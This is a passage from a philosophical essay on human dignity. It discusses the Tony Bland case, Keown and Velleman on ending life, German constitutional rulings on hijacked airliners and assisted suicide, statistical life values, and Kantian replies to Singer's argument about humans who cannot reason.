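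Dworkin's theory has a more serious problem if we treat it as an account of human worth. A child whose parents neglected her has had less invested in her than a child whose parents doted on her, but nobody thinks her life is less sacred. Dworkin could reply that nature has invested equally in both, and that the sacredness of life is in any case a separate question from people's rights and interests. The second reply is better, but it means that his theory explains why we regret a death and not what we owe to the person.

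### The view that every human life is inviolable

All three philosophers imply that being alive was no longer any good to Bland. The legal scholar John Keown thinks it is dangerous to believe this about anyone. In *The Law and Ethics of Medicine*, Keown (2012) defends the inviolability of life against two rival views. Vitalists believe that doctors must preserve life whenever they can. Supporters of what he calls the "Quality of life" view believe that life is valuable only because it makes worthwhile activities possible, so some lives are not worth living and doctors may end them. Keown regards life as a basic good, worth having in itself, like friendship and the appreciation of beauty. The sick and the dying still share in this good as far as they can. But he does not regard it as the highest good, and his principle absolutely forbids only attempts to end a patient's life, whether by an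 act or by an omission.

Keown bases this on a dignity that all human beings have by nature. He says that human nature includes "radical capacities" for understanding and free choice, which people have even when they cannot use them. He compares this to having the capacity to speak Swahili without ever having learned it. If dignity depended on actual abilities, we would have to decide how much ability was enough. Keown argues that any such line would be arbitrary, and that basic rights would then be arbitrary too.

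His position still allows doctors to give a dying patient painkillers that will shorten her life, provided that they foresee her death but do not intend it. They may also withhold a treatment that is useless or too burdensome. But they may not decide that the patient, rather than the treatment, is no longer worthwhile. Finnis, another defender of the inviolability of life, describes the view he opposes as the belief that some conditions demean a patient's dignity, so that respect for the patient requires ending his life. That belief is close to what Hoffmann wrote about Bland.

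Keown thinks the doctors could arguably have stopped feeding Bland, because the tube could do nothing to restore him to health, but he objects to the judges' reasons. They said that Bland's existence was no benefit to him, and most of those in the House of Lords thought the doctors intended him to die. Keown agrees with one of them, Lord Mustill, that this left the law "morally and intellectually misshapen", since it forbade intentional killing by an act and allowed it by an omission.

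This criticism of the law is good, but Keown's own solution is hard to reconcile with his account of life. The tube did keep Bland alive. If life is good in itself and Bland still shared in it, then the feeding gave him something good, and it did not burden him because he could feel nothing. Keown replies that medicine aims to restore health, or failing that to relieve symptoms. This may be true of medicine, but it does not explain why preserving a basic good did not justify tube feeding. The feeding is easier to call futile if one already thinks, with Raz, that survival alone was worth nothing to Bland.

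Keown's test of intention also makes a great deal depend on the doctors' state of mind. He quotes an example from an article by Lord Goff, in which a man blows up a plane to claim the insurance on a parcel. The man would be delighted to see the pilot parachute to safety, so he does not intend the pilot's death. But if Bland had gone on living for years without the tube, his parents and doctors would not have been delighted, which suggests that they intended his death. On Keown's view, it would then have been wrong for them to stop the feeding, although a doctor who stopped it only because he thought it useless could have acted rightly.

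The comparison with Swahili does not fit Bland very well either, because someone who has never learned the language still has a brain that could learn it, while Bland had lost the part of his brain he would have needed. Keown can say that Bland still belonged to a kind of being that reasons, but this is a claim about human beings in general, and Keown would need a further argument to show that it gives each of them the same worth. Kant's view is no easier to apply, because in the texts where he attributes dignity to beings capable of morality, he does not say whether a human being who permanently loses that capacity still has dignity.

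### Velleman on ending a life for the person's own good

Bland could not benefit from death, since nothing could be better or worse for him. The usual argument for helping a conscious patient in pain to die is that death would be better for her than living. Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, tries to show that this can never be enough to justify it. He was responding to a brief that Dworkin and other philosophers had sent to the United States Supreme Court in support of assisted suicide. He recalls a dinner with philosophers while he was secretly undergoing chemotherapy, at which one of them said he would rather enjoy smoking and die early than quit. Velleman felt insulted, and he explains why in the article.

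Velleman starts from Stephen Darwall's view that what is good for a person is what it would be rational to want for that person's sake. If so, a person's good matters only if the person matters. People who hate themselves after doing something shameful often stop caring what happens to them, and he thinks this makes sense, because they no longer believe they are worth caring about. A person's worth cannot itself be a benefit to somebody, or we would have to ask why that somebody mattered. It must be a value *in* the person rather than *for* anyone, which is what Kant called dignity.

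Velleman infers that nobody can weigh a person's good against the person. A means is valuable only because of its end, so sacrificing the end for the means would be absurd. He thinks people make this mistake when they end their lives because they are not getting enough out of them, or when they smoke and accept an early death in return for pleasure. They trade a person for benefits, as they would by selling themselves into slavery. He holds that we should usually defer to others about what is good for them, but not about whether they have dignity, because that is not their private affair. Velleman therefore denies that there is a general right to choose between life and death. Germany's constitutional court recognised such a right in 2020.

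Frances Kamm, whom Velleman quotes, thinks that someone may accept that being a person has great value and still "decline the honor" when unbearable pain takes over her whole life. Velleman answers that dignity is not an honour that anyone can decline, nor something that pain can outweigh. This is a fair reply to Kamm's wording, but a defender of assisted dying does not have to weigh anything against the patient's worth. The defender can say that the patient's pain matters, and that we should help her escape it, because she matters enormously.

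An owner who has a vet put down a dog with a painful, incurable cancer does it for the dog's sake. The dog's pain matters only because the dog does, yet she is not trading the dog for relief or showing that she thinks it worthless. Velleman would answer that a dog has no dignity, but his argument about what is good for someone applies to dogs as much as to people. So the fact that a person's good depends on the person's worth cannot by itself show that ending her life for her own good is wrong. Velleman also needs the claim that the value we respond to when we care about someone is the same value that Kant tells us to respect. He admits in a footnote that this claim is a leap, and he defends it in another article. Without that claim, caring about someone might be a reason to help her die even if respecting her were not.

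Velleman permits some suicides. He points out that the worth of persons requires us to respect those who exist, which need not mean keeping them in existence. Honour guards burn tattered flags out of respect for them, and in his view a person may similarly choose death when she can no longer keep both her life and her dignity. Truly unbearable pain can put her in this position, because someone who can think only of relief can no longer choose any other ends. Velleman can therefore accept Kamm's case, but for a different reason. His view also means that a patient who foresees such pain, and can still think clearly about it, has to wait to choose death until the pain has begun to destroy her ability to decide.

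Velleman does not discuss Bland, but his view fairly clearly implies that doctors could permissibly let Bland's body die. He holds that the person is sacred, not the human organism, and uses this to explain why a fetus may be alive and human without having the worth of a person. In Bland's case, likewise, no one would be giving up a person in exchange for a benefit.

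## Human dignity in law since 1949 and the weighing of lives

The judges in Tony Bland's case had no written constitution to guide them when they appealed to dignity. German judges have had one since 1949, and its first article makes human dignity inviolable. They have used that article to decide whether the state may kill innocent people to save others, and whether an adult may seek help to die even when not ill.

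### Dignity in the texts of 1948 and 1949

"Dignity" had only recently come to mean a worth that everyone has without earning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no stable use of the word in this sense before about 1830–1850. Political movements then took it up, as McCrudden shows in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (2008). The French Republic abolished slavery in 1848 as an affront to human dignity, socialists spoke of the dignity of labour, and from 1891 the popes based a social teaching on the dignity of man as made in God's image. By 1940 the word appeared in the constitutions of Mexico, Portugal, Ireland and Cuba, among others.

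The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in December 1948, opens by recognizing the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family. Under Article 1, all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. The Canadian lawyer John Humphrey had left dignity out of the first draft. The French jurist René Cassin added it, following the United Nations Charter of 1945, but Humphrey thought the addition contributed nothing. When the South African delegate questioned the word, Eleanor Roosevelt answered that it was included to explain why human beings have rights.

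It explains less than she hoped, because the drafters did not say what dignity is based on. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain had advised them to agree on which practices to forbid, such as torture, without trying to agree on why. McCrudden concludes that dignity served as a placeholder that each delegation could fill with its own theory. Kant plays no part in his account of the drafting. Article 1 does describe people as endowed with reason and conscience, but Cicero and the Catholic tradition had said much the same.

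The West Germans who drafted a constitution in the same months had the Nazi state in mind. A draft quoted by the University of Passau opened with the statement that the state exists for the sake of man, not the other way round. The Parliamentary Council dropped that sentence but kept the next one, on dignity. Article 1 of the Basic Law, which the council adopted on 8 May 1949, makes human dignity inviolable and obliges all public authority to respect and protect it.

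Kant was one of several sources for this article. McCrudden lists Catholic, social democratic and Kantian influences, and notes that the final text contains no particular philosophy of dignity. Theodor Heuss, later the first federal president, called the article a "non-interpreted thesis". Goos, in *Würde des Menschen* (2013), argues from the council's records that its members meant something more definite, an inner freedom. The Social Democrat Carlo Schmid, for example, cited the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who thought that even a galley slave chained to his bench could be free. Kant, by contrast, based dignity on the capacity to make moral laws.

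### The rule against making anyone a mere object

Courts needed a more precise rule than Article 1, and the jurist Günter Dürig supplied one in 1956. He wrote that the state violates human dignity if it makes an individual human being the object of its proceedings. The rule sounds like Kant's Formula of Humanity, but von der Pfordten points out that Dürig never refers to Kant when interpreting dignity. The Federal Constitutional Court adopted Dürig's rule, saying that the state may not turn a human being into a "mere object".

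The court's rule against treating people as mere objects is wider than Kant's prohibition on using them merely as means. An official who takes a child from her mother without listening to either of them treats both as objects, even though he is not using them as a means to anything. The rule is also vaguer than Kant's, and the judges say that they have to apply it case by case.

Dürig had a narrower view of who has dignity. In 1952 he wrote, "Having dignity means: being a personality" (translation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Dignity*). He thought a person ripens into a personality by accepting responsibility to God, other people and the community, and inferred that the police might be allowed to use force or drugs when questioning habitual criminals. The court holds instead that people have dignity whatever their achievements, and that nobody can lose it. Under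 German law, Kant's poisoner would therefore keep his dignity, which is Bader's view and not Dean's.

### The hijacked airliner

The rule faced its hardest test after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft and circled over Frankfurt's banking district, threatening to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and landed peacefully, but the German parliament still passed an Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) allowed the minister of defence to order the air force to shoot down a plane if warnings and milder force had failed, the circumstances showed that someone meant to use the plane to kill people, and nothing else would stop it.

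Six people who often flew challenged the section, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The court held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons to prevent a disaster of this kind, and that the section violated the right to life together with human dignity if there were innocent people on board. Parliament could have corrected the first defect by amending the constitution, but not the second, because Article 79 forbids amendments that affect the principles of Article 1.

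The judges argued that passengers on a hijacked plane can no longer control what happens to them and that the hijackers already treat them as objects. A state that shoots the plane down does the same, since it alone decides whether they live and kills them "as a means to save others". The judges called the suggestion that people who board a plane agree to be shot down if it is hijacked "an entirely preposterous fiction". They also rejected the idea that the passengers had become part of the weapon. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

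A more troubling argument is that the passengers will die anyway. The court answered that the constitution protects everyone's life and dignity equally, however long they have left. It added that nobody on the ground can be sure the passengers will die. The German pilots' association had told the judges that fighter pilots can get only so close to a suspicious plane and learn little by looking at it. The cabin crews' union had told them that the situation on board can change within seconds. The judges also mentioned the fourth plane of 11 September, which came down near Pittsburgh, possibly after passengers intervened.

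The point about uncertainty is a good reason to distrust such a law, but it would not apply if the facts were clear. The point about equality succeeds against anyone who thinks that a life with ten minutes left is worth less than another. But supporters of the law can agree that every life counts the same and still argue that holding fire saves none of the passengers and adds the deaths of everyone in the building. Most people also spend time both in planes and in buildings, so the law would make almost everyone slightly safer, and they would have reason to accept it in advance. The court has to answer that a reason to agree is not an agreement, as Kleingeld says about Parfit's man on the bridge, and that it matters whether the hijackers kill the passengers or the state does so on the minister's order.

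The phrase "as a means" does not quite fit the case, however. A surgeon who kills a healthy man for his organs needs the man, whereas a fighter pilot does not need the passengers and would much rather the plane were empty. The pilot resembles someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track where one person is standing, which many people think is permissible even though they would never push a man off a bridge. So Kant's prohibition on using people merely as means does not clearly forbid the order, and the German rule forbids it only because it is wider than Kant's prohibition.

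The judges had no such objection to shooting down a plane with only attackers on board. They reasoned that the state respects attackers as responsible people when it holds them to the consequences of their choices, and that the attackers can save themselves at any moment by turning away. The judges struck down this part of the section too, but only because the federal government lacked the power to enact it.

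The court did not decide whether a minister or pilot who shot down a full airliner anyway would be guilty of a crime, or whether citizens might have to give up their lives to repel an attack meant to destroy the state itself. It also limited its ruling to situations outside war. Parliament cannot declare the killing lawful in advance, but a criminal court might still excuse the person who did it.

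### The right to a self-determined death

In December 2015 the German parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to offer help with suicide as a regular service. Relatives and close friends who did not offer such a service remained exempt. Seriously ill people, doctors, lawyers and associations that provided this help complained to the court. Two of the complainants died before it ruled.

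The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020* declared the ban void. The judges derived a right to a self-determined death from the right to develop one's own personality, read together with dignity. This right includes the freedom to seek help from anyone willing to give it. The judges did not require people who freely decide to die to explain why, and they refused to limit the right to people with an incurable illness. They argued that accepting some motives and rejecting others would mean judging people by standards they need not share.

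The judges also considered the view that a person who kills herself forfeits her dignity because she destroys what it depends on. Citing the airliner judgment, they agreed that life is the basis of dignity, but they denied that a freely chosen suicide violates dignity. The person acts as a conscious subject pursuing her own goals, which the passengers could no longer do. The judges concluded that dignity is "the very reason" for self-determination, not a limit on it.

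Kant drew the opposite conclusion from dignity and condemned suicide. The German judges understand autonomy as living by standards one has set for oneself, which may be purely personal. Kant understood it as giving oneself the moral law, so in his view a person can follow her own idea of a good life and still act wrongly towards herself. In practice they disagree less than this suggests, because Kant counted the duty to preserve one's life among the duties of virtue, which other people may not enforce (6:383). He could have opposed a criminal law against suicide, though he could hardly have said that dignity gives people a right to suicide.

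The court said that parliament may regulate assisted suicide by requiring counselling, waiting periods and licences, and may act against social pressure on the old and ill. Parliament may not make help depend on a diagnosis, and nobody can be obliged to assist. According to the Australian Care Alliance, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide, a higher administrative court ruled in February 2022 that the federal drugs agency did not have to approve lethal drugs for this purpose. The group also reports that on 6 July 2023 the Bundestag, the lower house, rejected two bills that would have regulated assisted suicide in this way. Three years after the judgment, parliament had still not agreed on rules for exercising the right.

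### Does dignity add anything to autonomy?

If dignity means only self-determination, judges could apparently do without the word. The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin had argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003 that dignity is "a useless concept" that means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. One of her examples is medical students practising procedures on people who have just died. Some say this violates the dignity of the dead. Macklin replied that the real concern is for the wishes of the living, including the relatives.

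The judgment of 2020 supports Macklin, since its main argument would barely change if we replaced "dignity" with "autonomy". But other courts have used dignity to override what people choose. McCrudden mentions the French ban on dwarf-throwing, a nightclub entertainment. Manuel Wackenheim, who earned his living by letting customers throw him, wanted to continue, but the authorities stopped him in the name of human dignity. Dignity in that case did not mean respect for his autonomy. Macklin could answer that this makes matters worse, because officials can then use an impressive word to impose their own tastes. McCrudden's survey partly supports her. He finds that courts share the minimum idea that every human being has a worth which others and the state must respect, but agree on little else about what dignity requires.

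*Is human dignity the ground of human rights* rejects both Macklin's view and the view that all human rights rest on dignity. If Macklin means that dignity adds nothing to respect for autonomy, the case of a patient like Tony Bland shows that she goes too far. Suppose a nurse had posed his unconscious body for comic photographs and shown them to nobody. He had no wishes for her to override and would never have known, yet most people think she would have wronged him. Macklin's phrase "respect for persons" might cover this case, but it would then express the same idea as dignity.

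Autonomy does not settle the case of the airliner either, because neither the passengers nor the people in the building have agreed to die.

### One life against several

The American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways of taking rights seriously in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person can try to minimise the total number of rights violations, which Nozick called a utilitarianism of rights, or treat rights as limits on what she may do, which he called side constraints. The two approaches conflict if a mob enraged by a crime will kill several people unless the authorities punish someone for it. An official who wants to minimise violations will punish a man he knows to be innocent, while one who accepts side constraints will refuse, even though the mob will then violate more rights than he would have.

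Nozick interpreted Kant's principle as a constraint on how people may act. In a passage quoted by Bader, he wrote that if Kant had wanted to minimize violations, his formula would have been "So act as to minimize the use of humanity simply as a means". The German court reasoned similarly about the airliner, treating the state's duty not to kill the passengers as a limit on how the state may protect everyone else. Nozick left open whether such limits still hold when respecting them would lead to catastrophe.

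David Cummiskey, another American philosopher, accepted that this was Kant's view but denied that Kant's premises justified it. In *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996) he argued that they support saving the greater number, even if this means killing someone. Kant agreed that if rational beings are ends in themselves, we must help them as well as leave them alone. Because they have a dignity above price, we may not sacrifice any of them for money or comfort. But if five people will die unless one does, the people on both sides have this dignity. Killing the one need not express the belief that he is worth less than anyone else, and each of the five also has only one life. Cummiskey concluded that equal respect can require sacrificing the one.

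"Above all price" rules out exchanging a person for something that has a price, but he is right that it does not by itself forbid exchanging one person for five. Kant also says that what has dignity has no equivalent, which might mean that not even five people can make up for one. But this reading goes too far if it implies that we have no reason to save five strangers in one lifeboat before a single stranger in another. Bader avoids the difficulty by denying that dignity is a quantity.

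A better reply is that each of the five patients can claim help from others, but not another man's kidneys. If only one patient needed a transplant, nobody would think the surgeon could kill a healthy man to provide it, and four more patients only add claims of the same kind. The healthy man's claim is different, since he asks only that the surgeon not use him. In Kant's terms, he is an end the surgeon must never act against (4:437), whatever good she hopes to do. Cummiskey can still ask why claims not to be used should always defeat claims to be helped, when both rest on the same worth. Kant's distinction between two kinds of ends shows that his position is consistent, but it does not fully answer that question.

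The reply is weaker against someone who would shoot down the airliner, because the passengers' deaths are not the means of saving the people in the building, and the passengers have only minutes to live. If Cummiskey's argument succeeds in any case, it probably succeeds in this one.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments weigh lives when they decide how much to spend on road safety or clean air. Economists help them with a figure called the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from a hazard this year, and that each would pay 100 dollars to remove that risk. On average the hazard would kill one of them, and together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent that death. The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore 10 million dollars.

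The United States Department of Transportation set the value of preventing one death at 13.2 million dollars for 2023. A crash barrier expected to prevent five deaths passes the test if it costs 50 million dollars, or 10 million per death prevented, but fails if it costs 100 million.

The 10 million dollars is a price for small reductions in risk, although it looks like the price on a person that Kant ruled out. Hardly anyone who would pay 100 dollars to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would agree to die for 10 million. The figure also does not imply that money could replace someone who dies on a road without a barrier. Officials have to stop spending somewhere, and if they refuse to name a figure, they may spend 50 million dollars to prevent one death on the railways when a road repair would have prevented ten for the same money. Setting a limit with such a figure does not use anyone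 as a means. By contrast, a company that knowingly sells a car with a dangerous fuel tank because compensation is cheaper than a repair imposes a risk on customers it has deceived.

The figure comes closer to a price on persons when it varies with wealth. If the 100,000 people were poor and could afford only 10 dollars each, the same calculation would give 1 million dollars, and a government that followed it would spend ten times as much to save a rich person as a poor one. That would be worth in Hobbes's sense, which depends on what people will pay. The Department of Transportation avoids this by using one figure for people of all ages and incomes. Economists can object that this makes poor people pay for more safety than they would choose to buy. The objection is fair when poor people bear the cost themselves, but much weaker when the government is spending money raised from everyone.

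## Human beings who cannot reason, and the challenge of the 1970s

A government that spends as much to save one person as another treats every life as equally important, including those of newborns and of adults who will never be able to reason. Kant's theory does not obviously support this. He attributed dignity to humanity insofar as it is capable of morality (4:435), and a newborn cannot make moral choices, such as whether to keep a promise.

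In *All Animals Are Equal* (1974), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer turned this difficulty into an argument about animals. His book *Animal Liberation* brought the argument to a much wider public the next year. The argument has six steps.

1. Suppose that reason gives human beings a worth that animals lack.
2. Newborns, and some people with very severe cognitive disabilities, reason no better than a grown ape or dog.
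3. These human beings would then have no more worth than the animals, and scientists could use them in the same painful experiments.
4. Almost everyone thinks that this would be wrong, because these human beings do have worth.
5. So reason cannot be what gives it to them.
6. Whatever does give it to them, such as the ability to suffer, some animals probably have too.

Philosophers usually call this the argument from marginal cases, a name that many disability scholars dislike. Singer asks whether a scientist who would experiment on an ape to save many lives would do the same to an orphaned human infant. He makes the infant an orphan so that nobody can appeal to the parents' grief. He also thinks phrases like "intrinsic dignity" and "ends in themselves" only postpone the question, since we still have to say what every human being, including Hitler, has that no pig or elephant has.

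The fifth step goes slightly beyond what Singer has shown. If the infant has worth without reason, then reason is not *necessary* for worth, but it may still be enough. A Kantian can therefore keep the view that rational beings are ends in themselves and look for a further ground that covers the infant, though it is difficult to find one that does not also cover the pig.

Two cases make the Kantian replies easier to compare: a healthy newborn whose parents are dead, and a thirty-year-old woman whose brain stopped developing before she was born. The woman enjoys warm baths and smiles at the people who look after her, but she has never been able to weigh one reason against another and never will be. An early reply to Singer, *Some Animals Are More Equal than Others*, points out that infants are a problem for his opponents only for the first two years or so, after which children clearly outstrip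 animals. But someone could experiment on the newborn within those two years, and the woman will never develop the abilities that set older children apart from animals.

One could argue that the newborn matters because she will reason one day. Singer answers that a fetus has the same potential, and so do an egg and a sperm taken together. Opponents of abortion will accept that a fetus matters too, and others can reply that an egg and a sperm are not yet anyone who could have a future. Singer's other answer is harder to rebut: the woman has no potential to reason, so potential gives us no grounds for protecting her.

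### What Kant said about children

Kant never discussed anyone like the woman, but in the *Metaphysics of Morals* he says that children are persons and have an innate right to their parents' care (6:280). Parents bring a person into the world without his consent and on their own initiative, so they owe it to him to make him as content with his condition as they can. They may not destroy him as if he were something they had made, or abandon him to chance (6:281). Puls (2016), in *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties*, interprets this duty as an attempt to make up for the guilt of having created someone who needs happiness. He thinks it implies an argument against having children at all, which Kant avoided only because of his beliefs about nature's purposes.

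Kant does not explain why a baby is a person. He defines a person as someone to whom we can attribute actions (6:223), and nobody holds a baby responsible for anything. He also doesn't say clearly when a person begins to exist. He says that a pregnant woman who kills herself also kills another person (6:422), but Wood notes that he never quite says the offspring is a person from conception onward. Manninen, in *Are human embryos Kantian persons?*, compares conception to planting an acorn, which brings an oak tree into the world although the acorn is not yet an oak.

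A notorious passage about punishment seems to contradict what Kant says about children's rights (6:336). He asks whether the state may execute an unmarried mother who kills her newborn to escape disgrace. A child born outside marriage, he writes, has come into the commonwealth like contraband goods, so the commonwealth can ignore the child's existence and therefore its destruction. He still says that unlawful killing deserves death, but adds that the law will seem unjust as long as society is barbarous enough to make an unmarried mother choose between her honour and her child.

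Wood thinks Kant was trying to explain why people hesitate to call such killings murder, and doubts that Kant fully endorsed the argument about contraband. Wood may be right, but the argument is indefensible either way. If a child has a right to care simply because two people brought it into the world, it cannot matter whether they were married.

### Kain on the predisposition to morality

Patrick Kain argued in *Kant's Defense of Human Moral Status* (2009) that Kant's views on biology and freedom gave him a principled reason to count every human being as a person. Kant thought that every organism inherits predispositions, which develop if conditions allow. In the *Religion* he says that the predisposition to be moved by the moral law belongs to the possibility of human nature (6:28). So every human being has this predisposition, even one who never develops it. Kant adds in the *Metaphysics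 of Morals* that we cannot conceive how a physical process could produce a free being (6:280). We therefore cannot say that freedom begins when the brain reaches a certain size, and for practical purposes we have to regard all offspring of human parents as free from the start.

On this reading, the newborn and the woman both have dignity in their own right. The reading also makes sense of Kant's unexplained remark that children are persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* suggests that Kant either ascribed autonomy too generously or based moral status on something else. Kain's reading is a third possibility, that Kant ascribed only a predisposition to autonomy and thought this was enough for moral status.

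The argument is weaker as a defence of the woman's worth today. If her condition is genetic, and no surroundings would have made her able to reason, it is hard to say what predisposition she has, apart from belonging to a species whose other members have it. Kant could answer that the capacity for freedom is not a physical structure, so a brain scan cannot show that she lacks it, but a scan cannot show that a chimpanzee lacks it either. Kant denies the capacity to chimpanzees because none of them ever acts morally, and ascribes it to the woman because other human beings do. Someone who doubts that we should judge individuals by their species will not accept this.

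### Wood on the beginnings and fragments of reason

Wood argues that counting all humans as persons because they belong to our species is no better than counting only people who share our nationality or skin colour. In his view, belonging to a rational species does not make a human being a person, just as belonging to a species whose mature members are adults does not make a child an adult.

Wood argues instead that we can respect or insult rational nature in how we treat beings who do not have it. In earlier work that Manninen quotes, he compares this to loving God, which also requires treating other people well because they are God's creatures and made in his image. Similarly, someone who respects rational nature must respect those who will have it, used to have it, or have parts of it. Wood calls adults who can reason and answer for their actions persons "in the strict sense". He calls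 small children, and people who have temporarily lost their reason, persons "in the extended sense", and insists that they have the same dignity and right not to be killed.

This works well for the newborn. Anyone who cared about rational nature would want it to develop where it has begun to, and would think it outrageous to stop that development for the sake of an experiment. Wood generally holds that extended personhood begins at birth, because enforcing it earlier would require coercing the pregnant woman, who is a person in the strict sense.

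The woman of thirty differs because she will neither develop reason nor recover it. Wood can still say that she has fragments of it. He mentions the ability to care about others, which small children and people with Alzheimer's disease have. But he also says that some animals care about their young, that this gives us grounds for concern about them, and that no animal without reason should ever count as a person, even in the extended sense. If a chimpanzee cares for her young as much as the woman cares for anyone, Wood has to explain why only the woman should count as a person, and he cannot appeal to her being human.

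Wood's view also leaves it unclear whom we wrong when we mistreat a newborn. Many readers felt that Kant's reasons for looking after an old dog were not about the dog itself. Similarly, if we respect a newborn for her relation to rational nature, our reason seems not to be about her. Wood can reply that he makes her an end in herself with rights of her own, which Kant never did for the dog. But those rights still come from the value of rational nature, which she does not yet have.

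### Korsgaard on whole lives

Korsgaard thinks most of these questions are misguided. In her view, an infant is a rational being whose reason has not yet developed, not a different kind of creature that lacks reason. Likewise, a very old man with dementia is a rational being whose reason no longer works. On this view, worth belongs to the person, not to a stage of her life. Korsgaard said in her 2004 lectures that this claim needed a defence, and she gave one in *Fellow Creatures* (2018).

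We already think this way about many things. A man is still a father while he is asleep, and a court may punish him at sixty for what he did at thirty. It would be odd to say that someone gains the highest worth at three or four, since we naturally say that *she* was once a baby.

Wood objects to what he calls the "unity of the person", the view that a human being has the same moral status at every stage because it is the same being throughout. Some children die before they can reason. If a child is a person only because she will later be able to reason, a child who dies at six months was never a person. Someone who killed a baby would thereby ensure that she had never been a person, and so would not have killed anyone who mattered morally.

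Korsgaard can avoid this by saying that the baby was already a rational being when she died, whether or not she would ever have reasoned. But she then relies on the kind of creature the baby was rather than on what her whole life contained. The woman's case shows this, because no stage of her life includes reasoning. Korsgaard answers in *Fellow Creatures* that a human being who cannot reason is not like an animal such as a dog, whose instincts are enough to guide it through life without reason. The woman has a human nature that cannot work as it should, which is why she depends on others for everything.

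This difference is real and gives us a good reason to help her, but it does not show that she has a higher worth than the dog. Before Singer's essay appeared, the philosopher Stanley Benn had similarly argued that reason is the norm for human beings, so exploiting a person who falls short of it is unfair, just as stealing from a blind man is. Singer replied that neither the person nor the dog is to blame for how well it thinks. If it is unfair to take advantage of one individual's limitation, he asked, why is it fair when the whole species shares it? This reply is less damaging to Korsgaard's view than to Benn's, because she believes that we have duties to animals as well.

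### Kittay and McMahan

The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, objects to the search for a mental ability that everyone must have. Sesha cannot speak but loves music. Kittay doubts that anyone understands such a person well enough to say that she has the mind of an animal, or even knows what the comparison means. She also argues that a person's moral standing depends partly on relationships, and writes in *Love's Labor* (1999) that everyone is "some mother's child".

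McMahan, in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, argues that the comparison makes sense. The human brain develops gradually. A seven-month fetus has no self-consciousness and understands no words, whereas a chimpanzee has some capacity for both. If an injury or a genetic defect stopped the brain from developing at that stage, the person would grow up with fewer mental capacities than the chimpanzee. This shows that such people could exist, and probably do, but not that anyone can confidently identify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* warns that tests may miss unusual or non-verbal kinds of thought, so doctors have good reason to give patients the benefit of the doubt.

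Kittay's appeal to relationships is most convincing when it concerns the people in them. A stranger who treats the woman of thirty as worthless also insults the mother who has cared for her since birth. But the newborn in Singer's example is an orphan, and it would be terrible if she mattered less than a baby with doting parents. Kittay can say that the orphan is some mother's child too, even if the mother is dead. But so is every young chimpanzee, so Kittay must add that being the child of a *human* mother is special. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* defends a related view, on which a relationship to other persons can give someone a moral status that her own abilities would not. On any such view, though, we would like to know why other people ought to form the relationship with her, and the natural answer is that she already matters.

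McMahan thinks that moral status depends on mental capacities. When he asks his students why it is worse to kill one of them than to kill a squirrel, they mention planning for the future, language or knowing right from wrong. He cannot recall one who said "because we are members of the human species". Kant would have agreed that being human is not necessary for moral status. He thought there were probably rational beings on other planets, and they would be ends in themselves as much as we are.

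McMahan also denies that being human is sufficient. On his view, the woman has about the same status as an animal with similar capacities. It follows that we should treat such animals much better than we do, but also that killing her would be less seriously wrong than killing you or me. A newborn's present capacities are just as limited, although the newborn has a future to lose. McMahan is consistent, and he admits that these results are uncomfortable. Singer meant his argument to raise our opinion of animals, but it can also lower our opinion of some human beings.

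Some philosophers think we should be more confident of the woman's worth than of any theory that denies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Curtis and Vehmas adapt an argument from G. E. Moore, who was surer that he had two hands than of any premise a sceptic could use to make him doubt it. They are similarly sure that all human beings are morally equal and superior to other animals. But the claim of equality deserves more confidence than the claim of superiority. It is much harder to believe that scientists might be entitled to use the woman in a painful experiment than that they were never entitled to use the chimpanzee.

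### Why worth is equal if reason is not

Even among people who can reason, some do it much better than others. If reason gives us our worth, a brilliant judge should apparently be worth more than a man who struggles to follow a bus timetable. Singer avoids this problem by arguing that equality is a rule about how to treat people, not a description of them. The rule is to give the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them. A Kantian cannot say this so easily, because Kant bases his rule for how to treat people on what they are.

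In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) the American philosopher John Rawls offered a solution. Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside it. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property, because everything within the range has it equally. He thought people are equal in this way because they have at least a minimum capacity to form a plan of life and to act from a sense of justice. He counted undeveloped capacities, so newborns are included. He admitted that people who permanently lack the capacity present a difficulty, but did not try to solve it.

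Nothing in the geometry explains why it should matter whether a point is inside the circle but not how far it is from the centre. Everyone who passes a driving test likewise gets the same licence, however well they drove. We accept this because a licence only has to keep dangerous drivers off the road, but if we were choosing a racing driver, we would want to know who drove best. Rawls needs a reason to think that human worth, like a licence, is the same for everyone who meets the minimum standard.

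In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), the political philosopher Ian Carter argues that respect provides this reason. To respect people as agents, he thinks, we must treat them as opaque, which means refusing to measure how well they reason once they meet the minimum. If an official gave each voter an intelligence test before deciding how politely to speak to her, even the voters with the highest scores could reasonably feel insulted. Carter allows that a teacher or a doctor may have to look more closely, but denies that the state may rank its citizens in this way.

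Carter explains well why such rankings are offensive, but not why we are entitled to ignore differences we already know about. If we ignore them because people have equal worth, the argument is circular. He replies that respect is the right attitude to anyone who has reached the minimum, and that equality follows from it. This is not circular, but somebody still has to check who has reached the minimum. The woman of thirty has not, so Carter's account gives her no protection, even if it can establish equality among those who have.

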